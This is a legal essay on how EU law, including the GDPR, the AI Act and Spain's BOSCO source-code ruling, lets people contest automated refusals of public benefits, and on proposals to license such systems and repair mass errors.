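The Court had not ruled on this when Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt wrote in 2024. They rely heavily on *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment about the automated screening of air passengers. The Court held that passengers must be able to understand how the screening works so that they can decide whether to go to court. But it said the authority need not reveal the screening criteria during the administrative procedure. The case for an intelligible explanation is therefore stronger than the case for seeing the criteria.

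The GDPR also covers purely national benefits if the applicant is a human being and not a company. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied. The agency could not meet this duty by providing a complex formula, but it might do so by saying how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see.

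An answer like that would help the woman in Seville. If the agency tells her that she would have got the rent subsidy with a monthly income 300 euros lower, she will realise that it has her income wrong.

The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 matters here because Article 15 clearly guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. SCHUFA had argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court saw that, on this view, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank might be unable to give one. The same reasoning would apply to a welfare office that bought risk scores from a company and followed them. But if an official really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is probably outside Article 22, and the right to an explanation of the logic is much less certain.

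Conticelli compares how several European legal systems, the United States and China would treat two hypothetical refusals. In the first, a restaurant owner applies online for a COVID bonus. The platform applies fixed criteria, rejects her as ineligible, and does not let her correct the form or apply again. In the second, a local authority uses an AI system to assess an application to run a newspaper kiosk. The authority refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest, gives no further reason, and will not disclose the program.

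The first case is based on a real one in Amsterdam, where the authority initially denied that the platform's response was a decision. The District Court held that it was, so the applicant could challenge it. Almost all the legal systems in the comparison would give the restaurant owner a right to reasons, and hardly any would treat machine learning differently from fixed rules. The applicant in the kiosk case learns almost as little as the one in the first case, although the kiosk case looks safer because the authority makes the final decision.

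The countries disagree more about whether the applicant could see the source code. In the United States the developer's trade secrets usually prevail, while Italian case law ranks transparency above commercial confidentiality. In the Austrian view, she may not need the code if the authority explains which factors led to the refusal. That is probably right for a single applicant, since she wants to know what counted against her.

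### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, should eventually add to these rights. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to decide who gets essential public benefits. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties. Under the Act, the organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the one that uses it is a deployer.

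| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among their staff | Since 2 February 2025, with later changes |
| Article 26 | Deployers must supervise and monitor high-risk systems, and tell people when they use one to make or support a decision about them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 |
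| Article 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it seriously affects | Since 2 August 2026, read literally |

Authorities have even longer for older systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use when the new rules began, unless their design changes significantly before then.

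It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended Article 113 postpones the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 26 and 27 but not Article 86. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so an authority could argue that nobody has this right yet. Until a court decides, a person refused a benefit by a system would do better to rely on the GDPR.

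Parts of the Act already apply, including its ban on certain kinds of social scoring. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the prohibitions, certain transparency rules and the AI literacy duty among the provisions that regulators can now enforce. In practice, enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up the responsible authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

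Laukytė had doubts about the Act well before the postponement. In *Reflexión sobre los derechos fundamentales en la nueva Ley de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), she concludes that the Act protects fundamental rights but does not advance them. She would like legislators to ask not only how to limit the damage from AI but also what AI could do for rights, for example by helping people with disabilities take part in community life. This is a lot to ask of a regulation whose first stated aim, as she points out, is to improve the EU's internal market.

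Her criticism of the literacy duty is more convincing. The duty covers the people who develop and run a system, but not those whom the system assesses. Without some education in AI, she argues, people cannot detect problems or oppose harmful uses. This is a more practical version of her earlier concern about enfeeblement. The Omnibus did not resolve it, since the amended duty still concerns staff and others who operate the systems.

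Laukytė also finds gaps in Article 27. After the first assessment, the authority itself judges whether anything has changed enough to require an update. It can reuse an assessment from "similar cases", which the Act does not define, or rely on one by the provider, who has an interest in a favourable result. She is sceptical of human oversight too, because the official may be untrained, biased or tired, or may be there mainly to take the blame. These problems could weaken both safeguards, but an Article 27 assessment would at least take place before the system refused anyone.

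### BOSCO's source code

The AI Act may never help people who are refused the electricity discount by BOSCO, a program that the Spanish government developed and electricity suppliers use. BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so it probably is not AI as the Act defines it.

Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for transparency, reported that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified. In 2018 it asked the government for the source code and other technical information. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the specification and test results but not the code, citing intellectual property. Civio then lost in two courts, in 2021 and 2024. In those cases the government also argued that disclosure would endanger security.

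On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It held that when authorities use a program to decide on social rights, people must be able to check that the program follows the law, which can require access to the code. Neither intellectual property nor the alleged security risks justified a complete refusal.

The ruling served the part of good administration that Laukytė calls the right to information. But Civio had not applied for the discount, so it relied on Spanish legislation that gives everyone access to public information, not on an applicant's right to see her own file. A family that BOSCO refuses still needs to know which income figure the program used, and it cannot learn this from the code. The code can, however, reveal that the program treats a whole category of applicants wrongly, which no single file would show.

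### Old principles or new rights

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, see less value in this kind of access. In France, people have had a right to information about the criteria and weightings in public algorithms since 2016. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience unpromising, because knowing how a system works in general may not explain an individual decision. Their argument is convincing for a model that has learned from past cases, but less so for BOSCO, whose code contains the rules themselves.

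Galetta and Hofmann would apply existing principles at two stages. Before an authority uses a system that limits fundamental rights, legislation must specify what the system may do and on what criteria. The Court of Justice has said that clear rules are needed even more when the interference with rights is automated. In the passenger screening case, it also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. Galetta and Hofmann read this as a ban on technology whose actions people cannot review, not on machine learning in general.

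The second stage is the individual decision. EU law already imposes a duty of care, under which an authority must base its decision on complete and reliable information. Galetta and Hofmann therefore argue that the reasons given for an automated decision should identify the data the system used and show how that data affected the result. They are wary of software that reconstructs a plausible reason from the result, because the real reason may be different. Meeting their standard would require authorities to keep better records and judges to insist on them, but it would not require a new right.

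In *New digital rights*, Custers (2022) warns that lawyers who keep stretching old rights to fit new technology may eventually distort those rights. As a thought experiment, he asks which rights people would want if they were drafting them from scratch today. His suggestions include rights to be offline, to access the internet, to change one's mind and to have expiry dates for data. He offers them for debate without advocating all of them, and accepts that the gaps in existing protection may not be very large.

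These rights would do little to help someone contest a refusal. The right to be offline resembles the Spanish right to apply on paper, and an expiry date might stop an agency from using an old income figure. But the applicant still wouldn't learn why the system refused her. Galetta and Hofmann have the better argument on automated decisions, because most of what people need is already in the law.

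Laukytė can still reply, with good reason, that the law does not give everyone this protection. If the restaurant owner runs her business through a company, the GDPR does not protect the company. Article 41 does not apply to a purely national bonus. Kiosk licences are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not extend its high-risk duties to unlisted systems, however severely they affect people's rights. The GDPR may protect people whom BOSCO refuses, but the AI Act probably does not.

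Each of these people has to find a different law, and some may find only their country's general administrative law. That may be enough in the Netherlands or Italy, but their protection then depends on where they live. The strongest case for algorithmic rights is therefore that they would extend familiar rights to every public decision and state them in one place.

### When one mistake affects thousands

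Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, thinks even a complete set of individual rights would not be enough. In *Resh(AI)ping good administration*, he objects that Article 41 gives people no way to challenge a system's design before the system affects their own case. The law also treats each refusal separately, even if the same mistake caused all of them.

Sanchez-Graells is concerned with mass effects, which are harms that an automated system does to many people at once and that individual complaints may not reveal or repair. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 10,000 people and one in twenty appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, the authority corrects only 500 refusals and leaves the other 9,500 in place. If all 10,000 people appealed, the courts might take years to hear them. Kastanas and Pavlidis recount that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, risk-scoring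 algorithms falsely labelled thousands of families as fraudsters.

He proposes that an independent body should license AI systems before public authorities use them. People would have a right not to be affected by decisions from an unlicensed system, or from one that breached its licence. An authority that learned of a possible harm would have to stop using the system and put things right for everyone affected, without waiting for claims. It would also have to report the problem so the licensing body could re-examine similar systems elsewhere.

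A licensing test could well have caught the mistake in Seville if the program treated every back payment as a monthly wage. It would not catch a clerk's typing error in one woman's income, and she is the person most likely to notice it. Individual rights also matter to the proposal because the duty to repair begins only when somebody alerts the authority. The alert will often come from an applicant who has received proper reasons, or from an organisation like Civio that has seen the code.

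People can sometimes use individual rights to challenge the design of a system as well. The legal challenges in Oregon and Poland ended whole systems, and the BOSCO ruling will let outsiders look for mistakes that affect everyone. Kastanas and Pavlidis report that in the Dutch *Aerius* case, the Council of State held that authorities must disclose the fundamental choices behind an automated system promptly and on their own initiative. But courts seldom correct a design before it has done harm. Civio waited seven years for its ruling, and a family that BOSCO wrongly refused in 2018 had to pay its electricity bills in the meantime.

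Imposing duties on authorities when they buy software could prevent some of this. An authority that buys a program without securing the right to disclose how it works will have trouble explaining its decisions later, especially where courts protect suppliers' secrets. The contract could require logs, test results and the supplier's consent to disclosure. Article 27 of the AI Act will make public bodies assess high-risk systems before first use, but they will be assessing their own plans, which is why Sanchez-Graells rejects self-assessment.

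Licensing would have to cover simple programs too, or it would not apply to BOSCO. But an authority that needed a licence for every spreadsheet would get little done. A threshold based on how many people a system could wrongly refuse, and how badly they would suffer, would work better than one based on the technology.

For Laukytė, the objection is most damaging to the rights not to deal with a machine, because a person who uses one leaves the system unchanged for everyone else. Her shared record is more promising, since an ombudsman who could read thousands of cases might notice a pattern. In her 2024 article, Laukytė also considers collective rights. She argues that AI depends on data from so many people that the individual hardly matters to how it works, so it may make sense to treat privacy and non-discrimination as group rights as well as individual rights.

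The argument about mass effects is different. The families whom BOSCO wrongly refuses each have their own right to the discount. The legal philosopher Gregorio Peces-Barba, on whom Laukytė draws, held that the rights of individuals who belong to a group remain individual. But the families lack a way to enforce their rights together. The GDPR helps a little, because a non-profit organisation can complain or sue on behalf of people who authorise it, and member states may allow it to act without their authorisation. A duty to repair every affected case would help much more, since most of the families may not know that anything went wrong.

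### Interpretation or reform

The general wording of Article 41(1) leaves judges some room for interpretation. If an authority had never tested its system, a court could hold that the authority had not handled the applicant's affairs with due care, and annul the refusal. Other authorities would then have a reason to test their systems. This would extend Article 41 to the design of systems, but only after someone had received a bad decision and sued.

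Sanchez-Graells doubts that interpretation alone can achieve all he wants, because Article 41 and the right to a court in Article 47 centre on the individual. He is surely right to doubt this for the main parts of his proposal, since a court cannot set up a licensing body and is unlikely to read Article 41 as requiring payments to people who never complained.

Changing the Charter would in practice mean changing the EU treaties, which requires every member state to agree. Ordinary legislation is more realistic. The EU could pass laws for its own institutions, and member states could do the same for the offices that decide most benefits. Spain, for example, could require an independent test of programs such as BOSCO and make the government reopen every refusal that a mistake may have caused whenever one is found.
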